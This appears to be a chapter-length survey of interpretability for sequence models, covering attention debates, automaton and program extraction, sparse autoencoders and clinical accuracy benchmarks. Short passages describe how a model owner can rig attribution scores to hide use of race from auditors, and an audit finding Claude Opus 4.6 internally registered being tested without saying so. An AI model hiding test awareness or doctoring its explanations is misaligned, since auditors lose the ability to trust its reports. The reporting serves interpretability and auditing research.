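Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* argued against using attention weights as scores, a convenient choice because the model has already calculated them. According to Crabbé and van der Schaar, the paper's main finding is that a model's attention weights can change significantly without affecting its predictions. This can happen when several records hold similar information. If two records are identical, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce exactly the same mixture as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although they appear to rank the records' importance in opposite orders. In a recurrent network with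 attention, the hidden states at neighbouring steps are often similar because each builds on the one before.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued that a fair test has to consider the whole model, because its other parts learned to work with the original attention weights. Finding different weights that give the same prediction doesn't show that the model's own weights didn't contribute to it.

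Both sides are partly right, and the recommender results suggest that there is no general answer. On the plain Transformer, raw attention scored −0.95 for films, which is close to ideal. It scored +0.93 for videos, where blanking the items with the most attention lowered the predicted probability least. Nobody could tell from the attention weights alone which case applied.

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so a record with a large weight counts only if the output depends on that weight. It was more faithful than raw attention in every comparison in the table. But it reached only −0.31 on the plain Transformer with 1,000 items. Pandey and colleagues think this is because attention spreads more evenly over long histories, so the items' weights differ little.

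### Changing the scores on purpose

Someone who wants a model to look acceptable can manipulate its explanations. Ismail and colleagues cite an attack by Ghorbani and others that alters the input to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Balestra and colleagues cite a similar result by Dombrowski and others, using alterations to images that are hard to see.

A model's owner can alter the model instead. In the data where the second reading is always half the first, x₂ − 0.5 x₁ is always zero, so adding a multiple of it to a model doesn't change any real prediction. For example, adding 2 · (x₂ − 0.5 x₁) to a model that outputs x₁ turns its formula into 2 x₂, and integrated gradients moves all the credit from the first variable to the second. If the first variable were race and the second a perfect stand-in for it, race would receive no credit even though every decision stayed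 the same, and the scores would still describe the new model accurately.

A model can also be designed to produce misleading occlusion and Shapley scores, because both methods run it on mixtures of real and baseline values that may not resemble any real record. A bail model could use race for realistic records and a harmless rule for all others, and the scores would then largely reflect the harmless rule. Plausible replacements like those FIT uses should make this harder, because the altered records would be more difficult to distinguish from real ones.

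An auditor who receives only the scores could not detect either change. Comparing decisions across groups would still reveal their effect. Bento and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked false alarms for older clients.

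## Automata, programs and features recovered from trained networks

Attribution scores can show that a network used the first number in the delayed-sign task, but not how it kept the sign until the trigger. Explaining that requires describing what the hidden state represents and how each input changes it. For networks that read a small set of symbols, this description can be a finite automaton.

### Extracting an automaton

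The procedure that van Rossem and Saxe (2025) use in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* has four steps:

1. Run many input strings through the network and record the hidden state after each.
2. Treat hidden states that are equal, or closer than a small distance ε, as one state.
3. For each state and each possible symbol, record which state comes next.
4. Label each state with the network's output.

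They applied it to parity, where the output should be 1 if the string so far contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two memory cells gives these results:

| String so far | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0 |
| 0 | (0.11, 0.90) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | 1 |
| 10 | (0.80, 0.21) | 1 |
| 11 | (0.10, 0.91) | 0 |

With ε set to 0.05, only two states remain. State A covers the empty string, 0 and 11, and state B covers 1 and 10. The transitions are

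```
A:  0 → A,  1 → B
B:  0 → B,  1 → A
```

Every arrow leads to a state already on the list, so the automaton is complete and works for strings of any length. For example, the string 1011 takes the automaton through states B, B, A and B, so the output is 1.

Merging equal hidden states is always safe, because a recurrent network's later states and outputs depend only on its current hidden state and the new inputs. But merging states that are close and not equal can cause errors. In the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, cell p has almost the same value after a first input of 0.001 as after one of −0.001. After five more inputs of exactly zero, p is 0.99 in one case and −0.99 in the other. An extraction with ε = 0.01 could merge the two states after the first input and lose the sign.

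### When a finite automaton forms

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 cells on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton at each stage of training. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each of the 2,047 strings, which means the network had in effect memorised the answers.

When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the automaton eventually became finite. At that point the error fell for all string lengths at once. The network then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

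The researchers explain the merging by the fact that similar hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings should have the same output and the network is right about only one of them, training can correct the output for the other by moving its hidden state towards that of the first. This works only if the two strings also require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged met this condition.

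Their theory predicts that merging also needs enough training data and small initial weights. In the experiments, networks on one side of a sharp boundary got about half of a set of 100-symbol strings right, which is chance, and networks on the other side got all of them right. All the networks fitted their training data, so training accuracy could not have distinguished the two groups. An extracted automaton could have, because it would be an ever-growing tree for the networks that performed at chance and finite for the others.

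The finite automaton still had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe reduced it to the two-state machine above using Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges states that give the same outputs for every possible continuation. Two networks can therefore have very different automata before this reduction and still follow the same rule.

Results were similar for other tasks generated from random automata. In a small Transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, however, the hidden states did not clearly merge, although the attention patterns did. The procedure does not directly apply to Transformers because they have no single update from one hidden state to the next.

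### Queries and counterexamples

The simple procedure depends on a good choice of ε. An older method divides the range of each memory cell into equal intervals, but even two intervals per cell give more than 10¹⁵ boxes for a network with 50 cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids fixing the groups in advance.

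L* is an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from answers about individual strings. It groups strings that get the same answers when the same endings are added to them. In the parity task, 0 and 11 belong to one state because both have an even number of 1s, so adding any ending to both gives the same answer. When L* is applied to a trained recurrent network, the network supplies the answers, and L* collects them until it can propose a complete automaton.

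The hard part is checking the proposal, since nobody can try every string. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough automaton by dividing the hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. They compare the two automata and run any string on which they disagree through the network:

- If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the proposal.
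- If the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits that region.

This continues until the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a real error, because the network's output confirms it. But agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network on all strings.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven rules for accepting strings of 0s and 1s, such as "no three 0s in a row". None needs an automaton with more than five states. The method recovered the correct automaton from a trained GRU in under two seconds for each rule. In 54 trials with randomly generated rules, it recovered the exact rule 36 times. In one trial it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

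In harder tests, two networks learned to recognise correctly matched brackets among ordinary letters, with perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets nested to a certain depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the automata reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three. The search also found a string with unmatched brackets that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

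Another network, trained to recognize a simple format for email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method quickly found that the network accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. But the automaton it had extracted after three minutes had 134 states and was close to chance accuracy on the training strings, so it did not explain how the network worked.

### From toy languages to clinical data and text

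An automaton with one arrow per symbol cannot handle clinical readings, which are numbers from an unlimited set. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label the arrows with intervals instead. They record a network's runs, arrange them as a tree, and merge states that are both accepting or both rejecting and whose hidden states point in similar directions.

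The researchers tested this extraction method on the Tomita languages and on versions in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and numbers from −10 to 0 replace the other. The extracted automata had one to four states and 100% fidelity on all fourteen tasks. These results replace those in an earlier workshop version, in which the researchers found programming errors.

The researchers had to choose the intervals before extraction, and in this case they already knew that only the sign mattered. In a hospital, nobody knows the right intervals. Dividing 30 measurements into low, normal and high gives 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible symbols. Text has fewer symbols, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words would still give every state 50,000 arrows.

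There is also no reason to expect a small automaton behind a clinical prediction. The Tomita networks had learned rules that a few states can express exactly. A network that tracks how long a patient's blood pressure has been low must represent a duration, and an automaton would need 300 states just to count the minutes up to five hours. Clinical models also output probabilities, and an automaton that reproduces their yes-or-no decisions may put a risk of 51% and a risk of 95% in the same state.

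The email network is the clearest example of a network learning something much more complicated than the rule behind its task, even though the task used an alphabet of only 38 characters and the rule fits on one line. Slimi and colleagues leave real-world tasks to future work.

### Extracting a program

A program can express a sum or a count in one line, whereas an automaton would need many states. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained recurrent network into Python code.

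MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form, much as the Alignment Research Center's researchers did by hand for their two-cell network. Next, it looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. If a cell takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5:

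```
value = 1.5 × whole number + 0.2
```

The network's update is now a table that gives the next values, which are whole numbers or bits, for each combination of current values and inputs. MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table and puts that formula into a loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. The program it produced is equivalent to this:

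```
output    = 1 if carry + x + y is odd, else 0
new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, else 0
```

The program adds binary numbers the way people add on paper, carrying from one digit to the next. To add 3 and 1, it reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, lowest digit first, and outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4. The method did not build this carrying rule into the network or MIPS.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving meant producing a program with perfect accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of them from examples, and 13 of MIPS's successes were tasks that it failed. Michaud and colleagues had removed any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures all came from extraction. They were concentrated in certain kinds of task:

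| Task | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|
| Repeat the current input or one from up to five steps back | 7 of 7 |
| Running total, or sum of the last two to seven numbers | 7 of 7 |
| Parity of all bits, recent bits or zeros | 4 of 5 |
| Motion of a body under simple forces | 3 of 4 |
| Add two numbers written in base 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Running total with remainder after division by 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Most frequent number so far | 0 of 3 |
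| Smallest or largest number so far | 0 of 2 |

Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some tasks, noise puts a few wrong entries into the table. A person could still spot the formula, but MIPS can only find one that fits every entry. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stores information in continuous values, so there are no whole numbers for MIPS to extract. Clinical models probably have both problems.

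The computation needed to decode bits also grows quickly, because MIPS tries every way of assigning clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

A correct program can also be unreadable. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the program for adding the last five numbers starts with variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them with lines such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". With that step, the program stores the last five inputs and adds them up. Both Python programs give the same answers, but only the second explains how the sum is computed.

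### Fixed points of the hidden state

For memory that varies continuously, researchers often use a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak described in 2013. The researchers hold the input constant and look for fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. They then check whether nearby states move towards or away from each fixed point.

In the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, cell p has fixed points near −1, 0 and +1 when its input is zero. Around 0, each update multiplies a small deviation by about 5, so the cell moves away. Around −1 and +1, each update shrinks a deviation to less than a thousandth of its size. The cell can therefore hold either sign, and 0 is the boundary between them. Mapping the fixed points shows what the network can store and where it is likely to make mistakes, without reducing its memory to a list of states.

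In a larger network, a computer has to search for the fixed points and may miss some. The map also describes behaviour under a constant input, but a patient's readings keep changing.

### Sparse autoencoders

Networks with hundreds of cells rarely use one cell for one idea. Sparse autoencoders look for patterns across cells instead. For a hidden state h, they calculate the strengths f of many features and rebuild h from them:

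```
f_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)
h   ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_K d_K
```

Here d_i is the pattern of cell values for feature i. Training adjusts the patterns to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most strengths at zero. A hidden state of (3, 3) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), which uses two features, or 3 × (1, 1), which uses one. The method favors the second. This makes features easier to list, but it can merge two things that the network represents separately into one feature if they usually occur together, such as fever and a fast heart rate.

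Steerling's concepts and a sparse autoencoder's features both split an internal state into parts. The concepts are built into the model, and most of the named ones have labels from training. A sparse autoencoder is trained after the network, without changing it, and someone then has to name its features.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, adapted sparse autoencoders to intensive-care records. Each of their 1,280 features covers a small set of measurements and up to four stretches of time. A second network selects the features that matter for a patient's prediction. They applied the method to five models, mostly Transformers, that predicted death in hospital, readmission and long stays from 48 hours of data.

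The faithfulness test replaced the highest-scoring readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same measurement. The table shows how much this changed the predictions, averaged over the tasks and two databases. Larger changes indicate more faithful explanations. Rescaled gradients are the fix that Ismail and colleagues proposed in their 2020 benchmark.

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Integrated gradients | Rescaled gradients | WinIT | Random |
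|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on binned values | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The sparse autoencoder did best on four models but badly on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues attribute the poor result to how STraTS mixes information from different measurements, which leaves no hidden state that belongs mainly to one of them. A hospital would therefore need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

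Removing the features' restriction to a few measurements lowered the faithfulness score by 58% to 75%, but removing their time windows hardly changed it. The windows mainly help people read the features.

The features' names matter even more to readers. A language model wrote the names, and four clinicians gave a sample of 30 average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. When a language model compared written explanations in 50 cases, it preferred the reasoning based on features in 33 and the reasoning based on integrated gradients in 15. The features no longer clearly did better when the researchers removed the names, so the language model's added text accounted for much of the advantage.

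When Yeo and colleagues repeated the whole training process, matched features shared 77% of their measurements. The features are fairly stable, but the same network can yield somewhat different lists of them, so they are better understood as one useful description of the hidden states than as the network's own parts.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) apply a sparse autoencoder to the input series instead of the hidden states. The autoencoder breaks a series into features and rebuilds it, and is trained so that the model gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original. To measure faithfulness, they switch off the relevant features and record the squared change in the model's output.

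| Data | TimeSAE | Best other method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 1.78 | 1.86 (CounTS) | 0.92 |
| Human activity | 2.15 | 2.05 (CounTS) | 0.89 |
| Electricity, first set | 2.12 | 1.90 (StartGrad) | 1.00 |
| Electricity, second set | 2.09 | 1.70 (TimeX++) | 0.95 |
| Long jump | 1.86 | 1.89 (CounTS) | 0.91 |

TimeSAE clearly beat integrated gradients on all five datasets and scored highest of all methods on three. On the heartbeat and long-jump data, its difference from CounTS, a method based on counterfactual inputs, was within the variation between runs. Larger changes raise the score, so it can favour features that each cover a large part of the series.

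TimeSAE does not use the model's internals, so it can explain a model available only as an online service, but it cannot recover the model's mechanism. Like attribution methods, it shows which patterns in the data affect the output, but in units larger than single readings.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, where researchers at Anthropic hoped they would lead to a full account of how a model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that this had proved difficult and that the company's interpretability team now favours safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

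Part of Anthropic's reason is urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The team also has to investigate why models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside them at the time.

Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its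 output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

The descriptions need to be confirmed because training rewards only recovering the numbers. In principle, the two copies could come to use a private code in which a phrase about the weather stands for something else. The numbers would still be recovered perfectly, but the description would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, even though nothing directly rewarded truthful ones.

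Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful if it catches some problems that other checks miss. It doesn't have to be right about everything a model does, as an account meant to replace the model would.

### When an extracted mechanism can replace the network

The binary adder meets this standard. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to verify that the extracted code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof does not cover the network, which they had only tested on samples, but anyone who needs an adder can now use the program instead. Rudin describes this situation, in which a perfect explanation makes the model unnecessary.

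Such a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody can write one for the risk of sepsis. A hospital could instead test an extracted model against what happened to patients. If the model predicts as well as the network on new patients, the hospital can replace the network with it, even if the two sometimes disagree. If it predicts worse, the hospital has to keep the network and can use the extracted model to explain it, but someone must check that the explanation is faithful.

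High agreement on a sample is weak evidence for that purpose. If an automaton and a network agree on all 1,000 random cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.3%. The sample may also miss the cases that matter, just as the email network's tests included no strings without an @ sign. A targeted search like that of Weiss and colleagues is more likely to find such cases, although it cannot prove that none are left.

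Sparse autoencoders cannot replace a network, because they only describe its hidden states and lose some information in doing so, but they could help someone build a replacement. Yeo and colleagues found features for shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure, and these features raised the predicted risk of death. A researcher could add that pattern as an input to a readable model and measure whether its predictions improve, much as Ji-An and colleagues did with the rule they found in a network fitted to a monkey's behavior.

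## What readability costs in accuracy

A readable model can replace a network only if it predicts well enough. Nobody has tried ReMeDe trees on real sequences, and the comparisons for POETREE and tree regularization come from their own developers. Benchmarks that test many kinds of model on the same patients and outcomes are a better guide to accuracy, although most include few readable models.

### Intensive care

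*HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova et al., 2021) used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions in Bern, arranged in five-minute steps. One task was to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether the patient would die in the unit. Two others were to predict, every five minutes, whether circulatory or respiratory failure would begin within 12 hours.

| Model | Death, AUROC | Circulatory failure, AUROC | Circulatory failure, AUPRC | Respiratory failure, AUROC |
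|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, latest values | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.654 |
| Boosted trees, latest values | 0.888 | 0.912 | 0.389 | 0.693 |
| Boosted trees, with history summaries | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.388 | 0.708 |
| GRU | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.368 | 0.701 |
| LSTM | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.326 | 0.682 |
| Transformer | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.352 | 0.701 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the alarm threshold falls. Random guessing would score 0.041 here, because 4.1% of the test cases are positive.

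For predicting deaths, logistic regression's AUROC came within 0.018 of the best model's, although it used only the latest value of each measurement and the networks used the whole history. Even that gap is uncertain, because the test set had 2,231 stays and about 185 deaths, which by the standard formula gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The margin for a difference between two models on the same patients is smaller, but Yèche and colleagues don't report it. They report only how much scores varied between training runs.

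Logistic regression did clearly worse on circulatory failure than boosted trees, the best models for that task. The boosted trees did just as well without any history, so memory doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that logistic regression's weighted sum cannot express combinations of conditions. The benchmark defines circulatory failure as high lactate together with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports it. A small tree can represent that kind of rule directly, but the benchmark did not include one.

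### Simple to train and simple to read

Boosted trees can be hard to read, although they are easy to train and people often count them among the simple models. With its default settings, LightGBM, a popular boosting program, builds 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. The model can therefore contain up to 3,000 tests, and every prediction adds up numbers from all 100 trees.

In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) recommend count-based models partly for their interpretability. They counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in 388 categories, separately for the past year and for all earlier years, and gave the 776 counts to boosted trees or to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables. In their main comparison, one of these two had the highest AUROC on five of eight tasks. A pipeline of language models had the highest on the other three, and a pretrained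 Transformer on none. The counts are easy to understand, but Gao and colleagues had to use SHAP, a post-hoc method, to find out which ones drove the trees' predictions.

When boosted trees match a Transformer on a task, the task may not need a sequence model. A model that a person could read might still perform worse, since boosted trees are also hard to read.

### Health records

Those eight tasks use data from *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023). *EHRSHOT* provides the records of 6,739 Stanford patients, 15 prediction tasks, and CLMBR, a Transformer pretrained on 2.57 million patients. When each task had only a few labelled examples, CLMBR did better than boosted trees, but its lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

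Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, repeated the comparison with better inputs for the trees. These are the AUROCs with all training examples, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Hospital stays | Lab results | New diagnoses | Average of four task groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts | 0.764 (0.741–0.787) | 0.742 (0.729–0.756) | 0.734 (0.687–0.782) | 0.728 (0.700–0.757) |
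| Boosted trees on counts | 0.824 (0.804–0.844) | 0.841 (0.833–0.849) | 0.758 (0.724–0.793) | 0.777 (0.756–0.799) |
| CLMBR | 0.824 (0.803–0.845) | 0.832 (0.824–0.840) | 0.707 (0.667–0.746) | 0.769 (0.746–0.792) |
| Language model | 0.797 (0.773–0.820) | 0.842 (0.835–0.850) | 0.714 (0.672–0.757) | 0.769 (0.744–0.794) |

The average also includes the fourth group of tasks, findings on chest X-rays. On the hospital-stay tasks, such as predicting readmission, the leaderboard results in *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) give the original boosted trees a score of only 0.774. When Hegselmann and colleagues added measured values and time periods to the counts used as input, the trees matched the 0.824 scored by CLMBR, a Transformer. CLMBR's earlier five-point lead had come from the trees' poor inputs.

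Logistic regression remained about five points behind the trees on average and ten points behind on lab results. It isn't really readable here either, because the counts cover very many medical codes.

Some individual scores are too uncertain to support any conclusion. On celiac disease, logistic regression scores 0.758 on the leaderboard and CLMBR scores 0.557, but the test set includes only 13 patients who developed the disease.

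The order of events seems to matter little in these records. Hegselmann and colleagues gave their language model only the latest occurrence of each medical code, and adding dates slightly lowered its score. Using the first occurrence instead of the latest lowered its average score from 0.769 to 0.721.

### Where sequence models do better

A recent comparison in intensive care was also close to a tie. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained a Transformer on 127,332 intensive-care patients to continue a patient's record. To estimate a risk, they generate 50 possible futures and count how many contain the event. Across 19 tasks and 8,995 test stays, the Transformer averaged an AUROC of 0.836. The best of 144 models trained specifically for the tasks, a set of boosted trees given summaries of several time windows, averaged 0.834. The Transformer was better at predicting events that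 change care within a day and worse at predicting death. It also needed no training for individual tasks and beat the trees when the researchers moved both to a second database of American hospitals.

In other studies the sequence models have a clear lead. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compares a Transformer with logistic regression and boosted trees on sequences of blood tests:

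| Outcome | Transformer, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Myelodysplastic syndromes (bone-marrow disorders) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Death | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Within a single dataset, the simpler model therefore scores between 0 and 11 points lower. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), a pretrained model called MOTOR predicted several cancers better three years ahead than boosted trees did one year ahead. A difference of a few AUROC points could greatly understate the value to a patient of two extra years of warning.

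Boosted trees also performed poorly when outcomes were rare. Hegselmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on 387,464 people in the UK Biobank, where some diseases had only a few dozen cases in the training data. For new diagnoses, the trees scored 0.634, CLMBR 0.719 and the language model 0.743.

Additive models, the readable alternative that did well on Selbæk and Hammer's tabular data, are largely missing from these benchmarks. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) report that an additive network with curves for single variables and pairs of variables beat black-box models in most of their tests. But insurance tables have no time order, so the result is only weak evidence about how additive models perform on sequences.

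### Forecasting

In forecasting, simple models briefly seemed more accurate than complex ones. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2022) compared Transformers designed for long forecasts with linear models, which compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear models were more accurate on nine datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather. On exchange rates, shuffling the past values barely affected the Transformers' errors, which suggests that the models had learned little from the order of the values.

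PatchTST, a Transformer released the same year, reads short segments instead of single values and beat the linear models on most of the same data. Pretrained models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos followed. They learn from large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. On GIFT-Eval, a broad benchmark that Salesforce researchers released in 2024, pretrained models ranked highest in 2025. A linear forecaster is still a useful baseline in 2026, but anyone who chooses one for its readability should expect to lose some accuracy on average.

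Even a linear model may not be very readable. Forecasting the next 96 hours from the last 336 takes 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights. A person can plot them as a grid and see daily cycles, but can't check them one by one.

### Speech and free text

Small readable models are far less accurate than deep networks on speech and text. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported in 2012 that a deep network cut the share of wrongly transcribed words in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2017, newer networks had brought it close to 5%. The statistical models they replaced already had far too many parameters for a person to read, and no small tree or rule list is nearly as accurate as any of these systems.

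Simple models can handle some narrow text tasks. In 2012 Sida Wang and Christopher Manning classified film reviews with a weighted list of words and word pairs and got about 9% wrong, similar to Wang and Niepert's best LSTM. XLNet, a pretrained Transformer from 2019, gets under 4% wrong. No such list can translate a document or answer questions about it. Steerling-8B can do much more, but the layers that compute its concepts are opaque. In its developers' scaling study, adding the concept module reduced accuracy only slightly.

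### The Rashomon effect

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for a common situation in which many different models predict almost equally well. For example, five variables can be chosen from 30 for a linear model in 142,506 ways, and many of these choices may give nearly the same accuracy.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr used this effect to explain when a simple, accurate model is likely to exist, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They define two quantities for a class of models:

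```
Rashomon set   = all models with error ≤ lowest error + θ
Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of the whole class
```

The number θ sets how much extra error is acceptable. If the ratio is large, good models are common in the class, and some of them may be simple.

Suppose one model in 10,000 is good enough, and the class contains 50,000 simple models. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none was good enough would be 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. If only one model in a billion were good enough, the chance that any simple model was good enough would be about 0.005%.

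Simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that does not assume they are. This version requires that every good model have a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error.

The Rashomon ratio is usually hard to calculate, so they suggest running several very different algorithms on the dataset. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the ratio may be large, and a simple model is worth searching for. Their experiments on dozens of tabular datasets support this, although algorithms can also perform alike because they all lack the same important variable. In a 2023 paper with Zhi Chen, they argue that noisy outcomes tend to make the ratio larger.

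### Whether the conditions hold for sequences

The practical check gives different results for different sequence tasks. For deaths in the Bern data, all the models scored between 0.888 and 0.908, so a search for a readable model looks worthwhile. For circulatory failure, logistic regression was well behind, but boosted trees using only the latest values beat every network, so a small tree would be a better candidate than a weighted sum. For speech, simple models trail networks by so much that a search would probably fail.

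Noise could explain why simpler models lose less accuracy when predicting patient survival than when transcribing speech. Whether a patient survives depends on many things the record leaves out, so even the best model makes many errors and a simpler one can come close. People can transcribe clear speech with few mistakes, so the recording contains nearly all the information needed, and a model that captures only part of it does noticeably worse.

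Long memory makes the theory harder to apply. In the two-cell network for the delayed-sign task, the stored sign fades if one weight falls below 1, so a small change near that value can ruin the predictions when the delay is long. The assumption that similar models have similar errors is then too weak to be useful. The simple class must also contain models that can do the task, which rules out window models when the delay is too long for their window.

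Semenova and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data, so their results apply most directly to sequences that are well described by a few summary values, such as the latest blood pressure and its change over six hours.

### A fair comparison

Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data. She also asks whether it would be fair to judge readable models by comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

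A fair test needs at least four models, all tuned with the same effort and tested on the same patients:

1. a readable model that receives only the latest values
2. the same readable model with lagged features, such as the value six hours ago, the recent maximum and the trend
3. boosted trees with exactly the same features as the second model
4. a recurrent network or Transformer that receives the full sequence

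The difference between the first two shows how much history helps. The difference between the second and third is the accuracy lost by making the model readable, for a given set of features. The difference between the third and fourth shows whether a learned memory improves accuracy.

The Bern benchmark has results for the first, third and fourth models but not the second, so it cannot separate the accuracy lost to readability from the accuracy lost to missing history. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) describes a fairer baseline, a linear model that receives every value in the time window as a separate input. Hegselmann and colleagues' results cover the last three steps if logistic regression counts as the readable model. In those results, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees added 0.049 on average, and switching from boosted trees to CLMBR added nothing.

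When comparing models' accuracy, tuning them equally matters as much as giving them the same features. Lyu and colleagues tried 144 configurations of the task-specific models, which makes the near-tie with their Transformer more convincing. They also cite a comparison across five intensive-care databases in which patient selection and data preparation often affected the scores more than the choice of model.

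Comparing models by AUROC alone can miss important differences between them. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) predicted changes to children's antibiotic treatment in hospitals in China and Switzerland. With daily data, sequence models struck a better balance between finding the changes and avoiding false alarms, but simpler models gave more reliable probabilities. A doctor who acts on "a 30% risk" needs that number to be right, so the model that ranks cases more accurately may not be the more useful one.

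### Ten missed cases

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 5% of them have, which makes 500 cases. An opaque model detects 80% of them, or 400. A readable model with the same number of false alarms detects 78%, or 390, so it misses ten more cases.

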